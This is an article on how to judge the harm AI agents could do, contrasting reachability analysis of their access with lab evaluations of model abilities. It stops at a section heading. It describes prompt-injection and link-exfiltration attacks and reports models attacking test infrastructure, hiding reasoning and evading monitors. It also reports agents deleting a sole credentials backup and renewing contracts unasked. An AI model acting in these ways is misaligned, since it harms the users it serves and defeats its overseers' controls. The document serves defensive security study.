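# Reachability Analysis and Model-Centric Threat Modeling for AI Agents

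## Agents, deployments and two ways to model the threat

An AI agent is a language model that acts on other software through tools. It searches a mailbox, edits a file or runs a command, reads the result, and picks its next step. Reachability analysis and model-centric threat modeling are two methods for judging how much harm such an agent could do. Reachability analysis examines the agent's surroundings to work out which data, machines and people its actions can affect, while model-centric threat modeling measures what the model is able and inclined to do. The first method comes from security engineers, who have mapped access inside computer systems for decades, and the second from AI laboratories, which began testing models for dangerous abilities only in the last few years, mostly to guide their own decisions about training and release.

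Both methods produce a threat model, a computer security term for a description of how a system could be harmed. It identifies the assets worth protecting, the adversary who might damage them, and the paths by which the adversary could reach them. For a house, the asset might be jewellery, the adversary a burglar without a key, and the path a back window. If the adversary were instead a lodger, who already has access to the house, the window would no longer matter. AI laboratories use the term a little differently. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes threat models as "the specific ways that models might pose threats", which already puts the model at the start of every path.

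### The parts of a deployment

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes agents as models that call tools in a loop on a person's behalf. In its example, a user asks an agent to search the latest emails for news of an event and write a short account of it to a file on the computer.

The model only takes in text (or images) and produces more text, so it cannot open a mailbox itself. The harness is an ordinary program that runs around the model. It gathers the user's request, any standing instructions and the results so far, and passes them to the model as its context. When the model's output contains a request for a tool, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. A tool is a function that the harness can run in response to such a request. The tools in this example search the mail,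 fetch a message and write a file. The harness can also refuse a request, or hold it until a person approves.

Some tools are built into the harness. Others come through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting models to outside tools and data. An MCP server is a program that offers a set of tools, each with a name, a plain-language description and a list of inputs. The harness usually gives the model these descriptions, which it uses to choose among the tools. So whoever writes the server also writes some of the text that steers the agent. Christodorescu and colleagues count MCP descriptions among the external instructions that agents take in.

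The deployment also needs a credential, which is a password, key or token that proves to the mail service whose account a call is for. The credential's scope is the set of operations and data for which the service will accept it. One token might cover only reading mail, while another also covers sending and deleting it. The scope need not match the tools in the harness. If a token covers sending but the harness has no tool for it, an agent with a command line may find another way to send mail with the token. The next section defines this gap between permission and authority. Finally, the deployment has network routes, which are the connections that the machine running the tools can open. They may lead to the mail provider alone, to the rest of a company's network, or to the whole internet.

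A deployment is all of this together, with the agent's instructions, running for some purpose. Thousands of deployments can share the same weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, and have little else in common. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that operate browsers, desktops and terminals, separates the stage at which a developer trains a model from the stage at which someone attaches tools, sessions and permissions to it. After the second stage, a mistake that would only have produced bad text in a chat can delete a file or leak a secret. The risks also depend on the kind of tool. Mouse clicks work on almost any program, but a small error in the coordinates hits the wrong button. A shell command leaves a clearer record, but it packs many steps into one call, so each wrong call does more damage. Chen and colleagues also argue that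 what practitioners call an agent's ability comes partly from the deployment, since memory, interfaces and recovery mechanisms affect how well the same model performs.

### Manipulated, mistaken, misaligned

Suppose one of the emails contains a line of white text on a white background, telling any AI assistant to forward the three latest invoices to an outside address. The user never sees the line, but the model receives it in the same stream of text as the user's request. If the model complies and the deployment can send mail, the invoices leave the company. This is prompt injection, in which an agent reads instructions hidden in content and follows them as if its user had given them.

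Developers cannot simply train models to ignore everything they read. In another example from Christodorescu and colleagues, a user asks an agent to summarize an issue on GitLab, a site that hosts software projects. The agent reads on the page that the issue depends on a second one, and summarizes both. The user didn't ask for the second summary but is probably pleased to have it. The researchers distinguish such an adjustment from an attack by where the new instruction came from and how far it changed the task. Current agents have poor information about where an instruction came from.

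An agent can be manipulated, mistaken or misaligned. A manipulated agent follows an instruction that an attacker planted. A mistaken agent errs without an adversary, as when it misreads a path and deletes the wrong folder. A misaligned agent pursues something its developer and user do not want, for instance by breaking into a neighboring system to get a better score on its task. A threat model for agents has to cover all three, and each calls for different assumptions. An attacker can choose the wording and try again after a failure, while mistakes are not aimed at a target. A misaligned model may behave well whenever it has reason to think someone is testing it.

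Laboratories also plan for malicious users, who directly ask the agent to cause harm. In these cases the agent does what its user wants, and the victim is usually someone outside the deployment. Such misuse takes up a large part of the laboratories' policies. It is also one reason those policies start from the model, since the laboratory does not know in advance what the user will connect to it.

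### Threat modeling from the model outward

Most leading laboratories publish a frontier safety framework, a policy on how they will test their strongest models and what protections the results call for. The evaluation group METR counted twelve developers with such policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The first shared element it lists is the threshold, a level of ability at which a model would pose a severe risk and need new protections. The laboratories call what a model can do a "capability", but this report uses "ability" because "capability" has an older and quite different meaning in computer security.

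Anthropic's policy, whose version 3.4 took effect on July 8, 2026, is a current example. A model crosses one threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. It crosses a higher threshold, for new weapons, if it could replace one of the few hundred leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic will treat another threshold, for automated research, as crossed if its models could replace its entire research and engineering staff at competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons that plausibly include automation.

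For each threshold, Anthropic describes the "strong argument" for safety that a developer should be able to make and the measures it plans to take itself. For known chemical and biological weapons, those measures include classifiers that screen conversations, red-teaming (hiring attackers to look for ways past the safeguards), and security against theft of the weights. Anthropic does not promise to meet its industry-wide recommendations if competitors ignore them. Every three to six months, it publishes a Risk Report covering its threat models, the results of capability and alignment evaluations, the protections in place, and the remaining risk.

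The policy has one more threshold, for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, which depends largely on how a model is used as well as on what it can do. Anthropic lists it under the heading "Capability or usage threshold". It applies to systems that people rely on heavily, that have "extensive access to sensitive assets", and that have a moderate capacity for independent action and subterfuge. A developer may argue that its models lack the ability to carry out sabotage unnoticed, or lack the inclination. It may also cite monitoring and internal barriers that limit what the models can access.

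OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 shows how the tests work in practice. OpenAI judged the model under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which covers severe harm, defined as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI has been rewriting the framework since August 2026 because its models are approaching or reaching the highest thresholds, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In cybersecurity, a model reaches the "Critical" level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal.

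OpenAI began by testing Astra for dangerous abilities. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that some answers had leaked into the training data, so it built a second test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra did much better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two unreported flaws during the test. Working with experts, it also built an attack that took over a computer when the browser opened a single HTML file. OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level.

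In tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model comply with requests it would normally refuse, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests for help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of requests that get past the whole system should be smaller than the 8.5% Astra didn't refuse, because classifiers and account monitoring are additional safeguards.

In the alignment assessment, OpenAI gave models the hardest tasks from a hacking evaluation and tested whether they would attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried this in 56% of the tests. Astra never did, but the tests were simulations. Two days later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol had and is less likely to put incriminating information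 there. Astra could also sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when testers told it to attempt sabotage.

An alignment assessment is a judgment that can change with new information. When Anthropic assessed Claude Fable 5.1, it raised its estimate of the risk that misalignment would cause catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved during cybersecurity evaluations.

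### Threat modeling from the deployment outward

OpenAI's plain-language summary of the Critical level says Astra can do these things "with the right tools and access". A reach-based threat model is about that condition. It lists what the agent in one deployment could read, change or contact if it did the worst its access allows. The email agent can read every message in the mailbox and write files to a disk. If it holds a token that covers sending, and has a way to use it, it can also send email to any address. To a first approximation, none of this depends on which model is running, or on whether the agent is manipulated, mistaken or misaligned. The remedies are to narrow the scope of its access, remove a tool or close a network route.

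A model-centric analysis of the same agent would examine how often the model obeys a planted instruction, and whether it would ever forward the invoices without one. The result is a rate measured under test conditions, whereas reachability analysis produces a list of things the agent could affect.

*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) draws a similar distinction in safety engineering. "Downstream" safety, the field's traditional practice, assesses a product in the setting where people will use it. For example, a humanoid robot in a care home works close to frail people who may move unpredictably, so its designers limit the force it can apply and concentrate on the integrity of its control software. In a factory, the people at risk are mostly maintenance staff, and the most important protection may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they start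 work. AI laboratories practise "upstream" safety when they assess a general model before anyone has settled on a use for it. They judge risk by the model's capabilities and base their confidence on evaluations and red-teaming.

McDermid and colleagues, writing from the downstream side, find it hard to relate the laboratories' thresholds to hazards. Their field defines a hazard as a situation that could lead to harm, and a high level of autonomy alone does not meet that definition, since a model might use it to produce pictures of cats. They note that safety engineers may aim for one unsafe failure in a million hours of operation, while attackers in jailbreak tests succeeded in tens of percent of attempts. They do not call those results unacceptable, because acceptability depends on what the model is for. They also have some sympathy for the laboratories, whose general-purpose models can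 be deployed in far more ways than a motor can. One of them advised on an electric motor that a carmaker might fit to each wheel or to an axle, and covering every possible arrangement was more complex than analyzing one actual design.

The paper suggests that upstream and downstream work should inform each other. Upstream tests could identify general ways in which models go wrong, such as failing when conditions differ from the training data. Downstream engineers could then ask what that failure would do in a particular setting, for example to a self-driving car that crosses from France into Germany. Model-centric threat modeling is upstream work in this sense. A reach-based threat model is one part of a downstream analysis. It traces the paths from the agent to whatever it could damage, and usually leaves out how likely each failure is. The distinction has become less clear since the paper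 was written. The paper describes early versions of the Google DeepMind and OpenAI frameworks, whereas Anthropic's current threshold for misalignment includes a condition about access, which brings back some of the deployment context.

People disagree about which analysis should matter most in deciding whether an agent is safe to run. Those who start with reachability argue that a deployer can inspect and enforce an agent's access, but can only sample its model's behavior. Those who start with the model reply that a sufficiently capable agent will find routes that nobody listed, and that an agent with little enough access to be harmless is often too confined to be useful. The disagreement depends largely on whether a list of what an agent can reach stays complete once the agent can discover new flaws in the software that confines it. The answer affects whether deployers should give a model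 wider access when it tests well, and whether tight confinement makes it acceptable to run a model that nobody has tested well.

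## What it means for an agent to reach something

### Permission and authority

A list of what an agent can reach has to include whatever it can affect through other programs. In computer security, *Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003) distinguishes permission from authority. Permission is a direct right of access, so a program with permission to use a file can operate on the file itself. Authority covers every effect the program can cause, either directly or through other programs it has permission to contact.

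In their example, two programs, Alice and Bob, run on the same Unix system. Alice has permission to read the system's list of user accounts and to send messages to Bob, who has no permission to read the list. If Alice sends Bob copies of the text, Bob has authority to read the list despite lacking permission. In the version in Miller's *Robust Composition* (2006), Alice writes whatever Bob requests to the list, which gives Bob authority to change it. Bob could also gain authority through deception, as in the confused deputy problem, where an outsider tricks a program into using its access on the outsider's behalf.

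Even specialists find the distinction difficult. In *Permity*, Nicol (2026) suggested new words for it on a mailing list about capability security, and another member, Alan Karp, replied with the example of a web server. Only the server and an administrator have permission to read a home page's file. Someone who looked only at permissions might think the file was a safe place for secrets, but the server shows its contents to anyone who visits the page.

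Permission also depends on where one draws the line between the system that enforces the rules and the programs that run under them. For the email agent that has a token for sending mail but no tool for it, the harness permits running shell commands but not sending mail, while the mail service lets anyone who presents the token send mail. The agent has the same authority whichever of the two systems one treats as the enforcer.

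*AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) found this gap in a real product. OpenCode, a coding agent, has a Plan mode that blocks its main agent from ordinary file editing. The study checked 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the workspace or reading a file of credentials. Plan mode and the normal Build mode allowed the same 537, because Plan mode left the shell available. Gemini CLI's Plan mode removes the shell as well, and allows only 76 outcomes, compared with 552 in that product's other modes.

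### Two ways to bound authority

Bob's authority depends on what Alice does with his requests, so a diagram of permissions doesn't show it. Karp pointed out on the mailing list that a program's authority changes when the program it calls behaves differently, even if every permission stays the same. According to Miller, this makes exact authority intractable to compute. Analysts instead compute a larger set that is certain to contain it.

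One way to determine what an agent can reach is to consider only what has access to what. The analyst draws an access graph whose nodes are agents, services and data, and whose edges show which nodes can affect or read others. The agent's reachable set is everything on a path from the agent. Miller and Shapiro observe that this method implicitly assumes every program is hostile and will pass on whatever access it has. The method can therefore reliably establish that an agent can never affect something, but otherwise shows only that it might.

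Many of the accesses that an arrangement-only bound counts as possible never happen. Suppose Alice wants Bob to have temporary access to a third program, Carol. Alice can give him a Caretaker, a short program that forwards his messages to Carol until Alice switches it off. The access graph would allow the Caretaker to give Bob permanent access to Carol, so an arrangement-only bound must include that possibility. Anyone who reads the Caretaker's code can see that it never does this and can draw a tighter bound. Miller and Shapiro call such a bound "partially behavioral", since it uses knowledge of how some programs behave and assumes the worst of the rest. They recommend arrangement-only analysis for potential adversaries and behavioral analysis for programs we have good reason to think we understand.

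Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues (2016), in *Permission and Authority Revisited*, gave these ideas a mathematical form, which Koepe (2019), in *Object-Capability as a Means of Permission and Authority in Software Systems*, summarizes. Start from the system's current state and collect the later states that could follow from it. In each of them, find everything that a given program can affect, and take the union. The bounds differ only in which later states they include. Exact authority uses the states that the actual programs, P, can produce. The behavior-aware bound uses the states that any programs fitting a description, B, can produce, and the arrangement-only bound uses the states that any programs at all could produce under the system's rules. This gives an ordering:

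exact authority ⊆ behavior-aware bound ⊆ arrangement-only bound

The left-hand inclusion holds only if P fits B. For an AI agent, P includes the model, and B might contain the statement that the model never obeys instructions hidden in an email. If the model obeys such an instruction, its true authority may be larger than the bound.

An arrangement-only bound needs no such statement because it includes everything that any model could do with the same access. Tricking or replacing the model therefore does not change the bound. A behavior-aware bound can also avoid claims about the model if it relies only on ordinary software. For example, an engineer might establish from a proxy's code that it forwards requests to only three addresses, and the resulting bound would hold for any model behind the proxy. A behavior-aware bound becomes a claim about the model when the analyst leaves out an effect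 because the model would not, or could not, bring it about.

Both bounds assume that the system enforces its own rules. Miller and Shapiro analyze models of systems rather than implementations, and they leave out covert channels, such as signaling through the timing of an operation. A bug that lets an agent escape its sandbox creates an edge missing from the graph.

*Zero risk isn't the job* (Clinton, 2026), by Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, describes an agent that helped the company respond to incidents. The agent could read production logs, post in Slack and create new documents. In November 2025 the team moved it from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Opus 4.5 without changing its tools, permissions or prompts. During an incident, the agent found the root cause before the person responsible had arrived. It then used Slack to ask another agent, which could write code, for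 a fix. A human reviewed the fix before it went into production, and Clinton takes the episode as evidence that the controls worked.

The agent's permissions had not changed, and an access graph that included the coding agent would have contained the path. The worst outcome the team had come up with was that some mildly sensitive log lines would appear in a restricted channel. That estimate seems to have relied on an unstated assumption that the model would not ask another agent to act. Clinton advises limiting access and actions rather than relying on what today's model seems unable to do. His first screening question is less cautious, however. If an agent reads no untrusted content, he puts the agent-specific risk near zero, which accounts for manipulation but not for mistakes or misalignment. The incident-response agent would have fallen into this category, since the team judged that it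 read no untrusted content.

*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) proposes combining the two kinds of bound. A deployer may widen an agent's access as evidence of good behavior accumulates, but only up to a ceiling on effects that nothing observed during the session can raise. If the agent changes in a way the original grant did not allow for, the grant is suspended until someone reconsiders it.

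### Reachable surface, blast radius and completed effect

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for corporate security teams, offers three measures for comparing deployments. The reachable surface is the data and systems an agent can access, the actions it can take, and the places it can send things. The effective blast radius is the harm that enforced security controls still leave possible. The maximum completed effect is the most serious outcome the agent can cause before someone or something else has to make an independent decision.

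The guide applies them to an agent that summarizes customer cases and drafts replies. The agent can read sensitive records and prepare messages to outsiders, so its reachable surface is broad. If a person has to approve each message, the agent cannot send messages alone. But by then it has already read the records, and it may be able to disclose them through another path that needs no approval. The team therefore has to limit what the agent can read as well as what it can send.

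The reachable surface covers permission and part of authority, since OpenAI tells teams to consider what actions the agent can cause and which further systems and credentials become reachable. The blast radius is closer to a behavior-aware bound on authority, plus a judgment of harm. To estimate it, a team has to claim that specific controls work, such as a payment service refusing transfers above a limit. Instructions to the model do not count as enforced controls. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) also says that a warning in the prompt does not reduce the agent's access.

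Miller and Shapiro have no direct equivalent of the maximum completed effect, because their definition of authority does not depend on how many parties must cooperate. In *AuthorityLens*, Chen, Jing and colleagues supply one by finding, for each outcome, the groups of participants who can bring it about together but could not if any member dropped out. When such a group consists of a single agent, that agent can complete the outcome without anyone else's decision. An agent's maximum completed effect is the worst outcome it can complete alone.

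The share of outcomes that an assistant can complete alone can change a great deal while the number the whole system can reach stays almost constant. In the two approval modes of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, 597 of the 599 outcomes are possible, but 279 of those require both the assistant and a reviewer, so the assistant can complete only 53% alone. In Full Access mode, the assistant can complete all 599 alone.

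In one of those approval modes, the reviewer is another language model, which the researchers count the same way as a human. It is harder to establish whether that model decides independently. *Who Can Make the Action Happen?* (Wu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) groups components by who controls them. Under its test, a second component adds no separation if the first party can change that component's rules, produce all the inputs it accepts, disable it or bypass it.

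### Access the task never called for

None of these measures records what the agent's user wanted. OpenAI's guide gives the example of an invoice-processing agent that notices the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, and tries to renew it so that invoice processing can continue. The agent's access may well cover the vendor and the amount, but nobody asked it to renew anything, and a renewal commits the company to a contract. An employee would recognize the renewal as a new commitment and refer it to someone else, while conventional software would stop because its rules did not cover the case. OpenAI recommends limiting the agent's authority to its task and requiring independent approval for new commitments.

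In security, "authority" refers only to what an agent can cause. The word sounds like "authorized", but Wu and colleagues note that it does not imply legitimacy. Rob Meijer, another member of the mailing list, compares granting authority to lending someone a car. The borrower can use it to take a pregnant wife to the hospital, which the owner would be happy about, but can also drive it into a canal. The owner has no technical means of allowing only the first use.

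*Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) makes the gap testable. It counts an action as overeager if the user's prompt did not authorize it, explicitly or implicitly, and the action either changed something or read a location that the testers had marked as sensitive in advance. In one test, a user casually asked Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, to clean up a directory with five files. One was a backup that held the only copy of the production credentials. Claude Code deleted all five files. It had the access to do so, and there was no attacker.

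*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) is a benchmark informed by 44 real cases in which an agent exceeded a well-meaning user's instructions. It sorts the pressures that lead agents to do this into 14 types, only two of which are malicious.

Could access controls have stopped the renewal? *Bounded Agents* (2026) argues that actions outside the delegated task are failures of authorization rather than alignment, since they remain possible however well the model resists injection. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) proposes writing grants in terms of consequences, because permissions specify only interfaces. For each call, the service would certify a list of effects, which must include everything the call can cause, including effects on third parties. The list for sending mail to Bob, for example, would include disclosing data to Bob.

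A company could then allow the agent to pay approved invoices but not to enter new contracts. However, the payment service may be unable to distinguish a contract renewal from any other payment to the same vendor. Someone has to anticipate this and give the service a way to check, perhaps by requiring an invoice number that matches a purchase order. Otherwise, the company is relying on the model to interpret its task correctly.

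### Agents that only read, approve or advise

An agent that is only allowed to read the open web can still send data to anyone who runs a website, because loading a page means sending a request to the machine that hosts it. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains how an attacker can exploit this. The attacker plants an instruction for the agent to load a link to the attacker's site that contains a private detail, such as the user's email address. The site logs the full link, and the attacker reads the detail in the log. The user may notice nothing, because the agent can load the link in the background as an image.

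A list of trusted sites does not fully close this path, since many legitimate sites redirect visitors elsewhere. OpenAI instead lets the agent load a link automatically only if an independent crawler, which has no access to users' conversations, has already seen that exact link on the public web. Otherwise the agent must try another site, or the user gets a warning. This rule greatly reduces the blast radius, but an arrangement-only bound would still include the attacker's site. In principle, an attacker could publish one page for each letter, wait for the crawler to find them all, and have the agent spell out a secret by visiting the matching pages in order.

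An agent that can only approve other programs' requests may have no direct access to anything it approves. In an example from *AuthorityLens*, a bank has a case handler that can only request payments and a payment reviewer that can only approve them. Neither can pay a client alone, so the reviewer's maximum completed effect includes no payments. The reviewer's authority depends on how the case handler behaves. If the case handler is a program that submits every claim a customer files, a fraudster can trigger a request by filing a claim, and the reviewer alone decides whether to approve it. An arrangement-only bound makes the worst-case assumption about the case handler, so it includes every payment the case handler could request.

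The researchers also score this kind of shared power. A participant gets 1 for each outcome it can bring about alone, 1/2 if it needs one partner and 1/3 if it needs two, and its score is the average over all 599 outcomes. In the Codex mode where a human approves requests, the assistant scores 0.764. The user, who can complete none of the outcomes alone but is necessary for 279 of them, scores (279/2)/599, or 0.233.

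Some approvals take effect by themselves because they grant access to someone else. When an agent accepts an outside application's request to use its user's account, it adds an edge to the graph by giving the application access that the task may not require. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) puts these approvals in a separate class because they change who has access to the user's resources.

The hardest case is an agent that can only write text to a person, who then acts on it. Sometimes the text has effects before anyone reads it. Willison (2024) pointed out that chat applications fetch links in order to preview them, so a message containing a link can leak data without a click. With previews switched off, what the agent can affect depends on the reader. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) distinguishes a security agent that can disconnect machines from one that can only recommend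 it, but warns that people may approve an action without scrutiny when the agent has framed it as urgent.

An arrangement-only bound is too large to be useful here because it includes everything the reader has the power to do. The maximum completed effect may be too small, since a team that treats the reader's choice as an independent decision will stop tracing effects at the text itself. The test from Wu and colleagues helps decide between them because it depends on whether the agent produces all the information the reader relies on. A manager who opens the original invoice and calls the vendor is making an independent decision. If the manager sees only the agent's summary, the company depends mostly on the model's accuracy and honesty.

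## Computing reach through networks, credentials and APIs

Software can compute an arrangement-only bound from configuration data because the calculation requires no knowledge of the model. The analyst first makes an inventory of the agent's access, which is most of the difficulty. The analyst then draws an access graph from the inventory, applies rules that add edges until no new edges appear, and looks for edges to cut.

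### From an inventory to a fixpoint

The inventory should cover the agent's tools, the machine that runs them, and the accounts they run under. Jarmak lists credentials, file permissions, network routes, tool endpoints, delegated tokens, and services that will act on the agent's behalf. An inventory of only the tools named in the prompt would miss, for example, a cloud key stored in an environment variable, which any shell command can use.

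Credentials often cover far more than the deployer intended. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) describes an agent that connects to GitHub with a classic personal access token that has the broad "repo" scope. With this token, the agent has roughly 40 tools for working on any repository available to its user, and 16 of them can make changes. To summarize the open issues in one repository, it needs only two read-only tools on that repository. The inventory still has to include all of these tools and repositories, because reach depends on the agent's access, not its task.

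An edge from the agent to a service normally requires a network route, a credential that the service accepts, and an operation that the credential covers. A database password gives no edge if a firewall blocks the database's port. The analyst must also record whether each edge allows reading or changing. If the agent can edit a wiki that another program reads, the agent can influence that program, so the graph needs an edge from the wiki to the program. If the agent can only read the wiki, the path stops there. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends keeping two graphs, one for delegated authority and one for where information comes from and can flow. A tool belongs in both, since the agent needs authorization to call it and its output may contain an attacker's text. For a worst-case bound, one graph with labelled edges is usually enough.

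The calculation starts from a set R₀ that contains only the agent. Each round adds whatever the members of the set can reach in one step:

Rₙ₊₁ = Rₙ ∪ {v : u → v is in E(Rₙ) for some u in Rₙ}

Here Rₙ is the set after n rounds, ∪ joins two sets, and u → v is an edge from u to v. E(Rₙ) is the set of edges that exist once the agent has reached everything in Rₙ. E(Rₙ) can grow from round to round because reaching one thing may let the agent reach another. For example, if a file in Rₙ contains a key to the billing system, a rule adds an edge from the file to billing.

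The calculation stops at a fixpoint, when Rₙ₊₁ = Rₙ. The reachable set is then everything in Rₙ except the agent. No round removes a node, and every round except the last adds at least one, so a graph with m nodes besides the agent needs at most m + 1 rounds. Some researchers call the whole reachable set the "blast radius", according to the survey *SoK* (2025), but OpenAI's guide uses the term more narrowly.

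### A support agent with four connections

A hypothetical company has a support agent that can read the customer database, write tickets, edit the internal wiki and download software from a package mirror. Those four nodes are its direct reach.

An automation worker acts on the tickets by issuing refunds through the billing system and starting jobs in the deploy pipeline. A coding agent reads the wiki and writes to the code repository. The pipeline builds whatever is in the repository and installs it on the production servers. The package mirror fetches anything it lacks from the public internet, so a request for a made-up package name could carry data out of the company.

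| Round | Newly reached | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Customer database, tickets, wiki, package mirror | 4 |
| 2 | Automation worker, coding agent, internet | 7 |
| 3 | Billing, deploy pipeline, repository | 10 |
| 4 | Production | 11 |
| 5 | Nothing | 11 |

The agent has no direct access to seven of these 11 nodes, so a review of its permissions alone would show a support tool that cannot deploy code. The path through the wiki assumes, as a worst case, that the coding agent might follow any instruction on a wiki page. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, also connects two agents when one can write to a resource that the other can read, provided their combined access passes a threshold for sensitivity and spread. Parisel uses the resulting graph to find configurations that deserve a closer look, and does not treat a path as evidence that anything has flowed along it.

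The company can cut an edge by closing a network route, narrowing a credential or requiring an independent approval. Every path to production ends with the edge from the pipeline to production, so one approval step there protects production. Protecting billing as well takes two cuts, because the path from tickets through the worker to billing shares no edge with the path from the wiki through the coding agent, repository and pipeline to production. A single cut cannot block both. In general, the smallest number of cuts that blocks every path equals the largest number of paths that have no edges in common.

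More than one pair of cuts would work. If the company requires approval for every refund and every deployment, the agent can still reach nine of the 11 nodes, including the repository and the pipeline. The company could instead stop the worker from acting on tickets and the coding agent from reading the wiki. The agent would then reach only five nodes, and human programmers could deploy as before, but both automations would be much less useful. Neither pair stops the agent from reading customer records and leaking them through the mirror, so preventing that requires a separate cut.

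Suppose an employee once pasted a billing key into a wiki page, and the network lets the agent connect to billing. A rule then adds an edge from the wiki to billing. The reachable set is still the same 11 nodes, but cutting off the worker and the coding agent no longer protects billing. The analyst therefore has to keep the edges as well as the list of reachable nodes.

*ResidualAuth* (2026) similarly proves that, when access can be delegated, a list of who has access is not enough to determine who keeps it after a revocation. Suppose an owner gives two agents access to a file, and the first agent also shares its access with the second. The list is the same with or without this extra grant, but if the owner later revokes its own grant to the second agent, that agent may keep its access through the first.

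### The limits of what an algorithm can decide

The support agent's graph has a fixed set of nodes, but in a real system, programs create files, accounts and other programs, and pass rights among them. In *Protection in Operating Systems*, Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) asked whether an algorithm could still work out who might gain access to what.

"Protection in Operating Systems" represents a system as a matrix with a row for each subject, such as a running program, and a column for each object, such as a file. Each cell contains the subject's rights to the object. A command checks for certain rights in certain cells and, if they are present, adds or deletes rights or creates or destroys subjects and objects. For example, a command might let the owner of a file give another program the right to read the file. A starting matrix is safe for a given right if no sequence of commands can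 put that right into a cell that did not already have it.

Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can decide safety for every such system. Their proof uses access rights to simulate a Turing machine, an abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each cell of the tape is represented by a subject that owns the subject for the next cell. The rights a subject has over itself record the symbol in its cell and, if the machine is currently reading that cell, the machine's internal state. Each move of the machine becomes a command. A particular right leaks exactly when the machine reaches its final state, and no algorithm can predict for every machine whether that will happen.

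Undecidability does not rule out proving that a particular system is safe, or finding an algorithm for a restricted family of systems. Harrison and colleagues found one for systems in which each command performs a single operation, though they considered such systems unrealistic. They also pointed out that real computers have limited memory, which makes safety decidable but not easy. If no command can create anything, the problem is "complete in polynomial space", which probably means that the time needed grows exponentially in the worst case. Tripunitara and Li's *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited* later corrected two errors in the original paper, one of which came from wrongly assuming that deletions could be ignored in the single-operation case, but the undecidability theorem still holds.

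Harrison and colleagues advised that an analyst testing whether a right can leak should usually first remove the subjects trusted not to pass it on. Otherwise the answer will often be a trivial "unsafe", because an owner can always give access away. If the trusted subject is an AI agent, however, removing it makes the result a behavior-aware bound, because the result then assumes that the agent won't pass the right on.

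The take-grant model avoids undecidability by fixing the rules for passing rights. Bishop's *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model* describes four of these rules. A subject with the "take" right over a node can acquire any right the node has. A subject with the "grant" right over a node can give it any right the subject has. Subjects can also create new nodes and give up rights. Under these rules, an algorithm can decide in time proportional to the size of the graph whether one node could ever gain a given right over another, even if subjects can create unlimited new nodes.

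The algorithm is fast because two cooperating subjects can pass rights in both directions if either has a take or grant edge to the other. The analyst can therefore treat a connected group of subjects as an "island" whose members share all their rights, and then look for bridges between islands.

Bishop gives separate rules for cases where information moves without a transfer of rights. If one user writes to a mailbox that another reads, information flows to the reader. The support agent influences the automation worker in the same way, by writing tickets. The agent never receives the worker's credential, so an analysis that tracked only transfers of rights would miss the agent's path to billing.

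### Attack graphs and access that never goes away

Network defenders face a similar problem when they work out how an intruder could move from one machine to the next. They draw attack graphs, which combine configuration data with known software flaws. In early versions, each node was a snapshot of the entire network, and the number of possible snapshots grew exponentially. In *A Scalable Approach to Attack Graph Generation*, Ou, Boyer and McQueen (2006) ran one such tool on ten machines with five flaws each, which took about 15 minutes and produced ten million edges.

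Ou and colleagues instead made each node a single fact, such as "the attacker can write to this folder on the file server". Rules derive new facts from old ones. For example, if a workstation loads its programs from that folder, the attacker can replace one with a malicious version and take over the workstation when somebody runs it. Their tool applied the rules repeatedly until no new facts followed, and handled fully connected networks of 1,000 machines on one Pentium 4 computer.

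The saving depends on monotonicity, the assumption that an intruder never has to give up access already gained. Each fact then needs to become true only once, and the order of independent steps stops mattering. Without this assumption, the graphs can be enormous. *Attack Graph Generation on HPC Clusters* (Li and Hale, 2025) recorded whole network states for 150 computers, a fifth of which had a flaw. The graph had 5.9 million states and 56.6 million edges, and took up 13.5 gigabytes.

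The fixpoint calculation for the support agent also assumes monotonicity. It may therefore overstate what the agent can do at any one moment, for example by counting an expired token together with one issued later. This is usually acceptable in a worst-case bound, since the agent may have copied data while the first token was valid.

As Bishop recounts, Harrison and Ruzzo showed that safety can be undecidable even in a monotonic system, where nothing is ever deleted. Attack graphs are manageable because the analyst not only assumes monotonicity but also fixes the list of machines and privileges in advance. An agent that can create accounts or start virtual machines can add to that list. One solution is to represent all the accounts it might create as a single node with the most access any of them could have. This makes the bound looser, but the calculation still ends.

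### Reach in a real cloud

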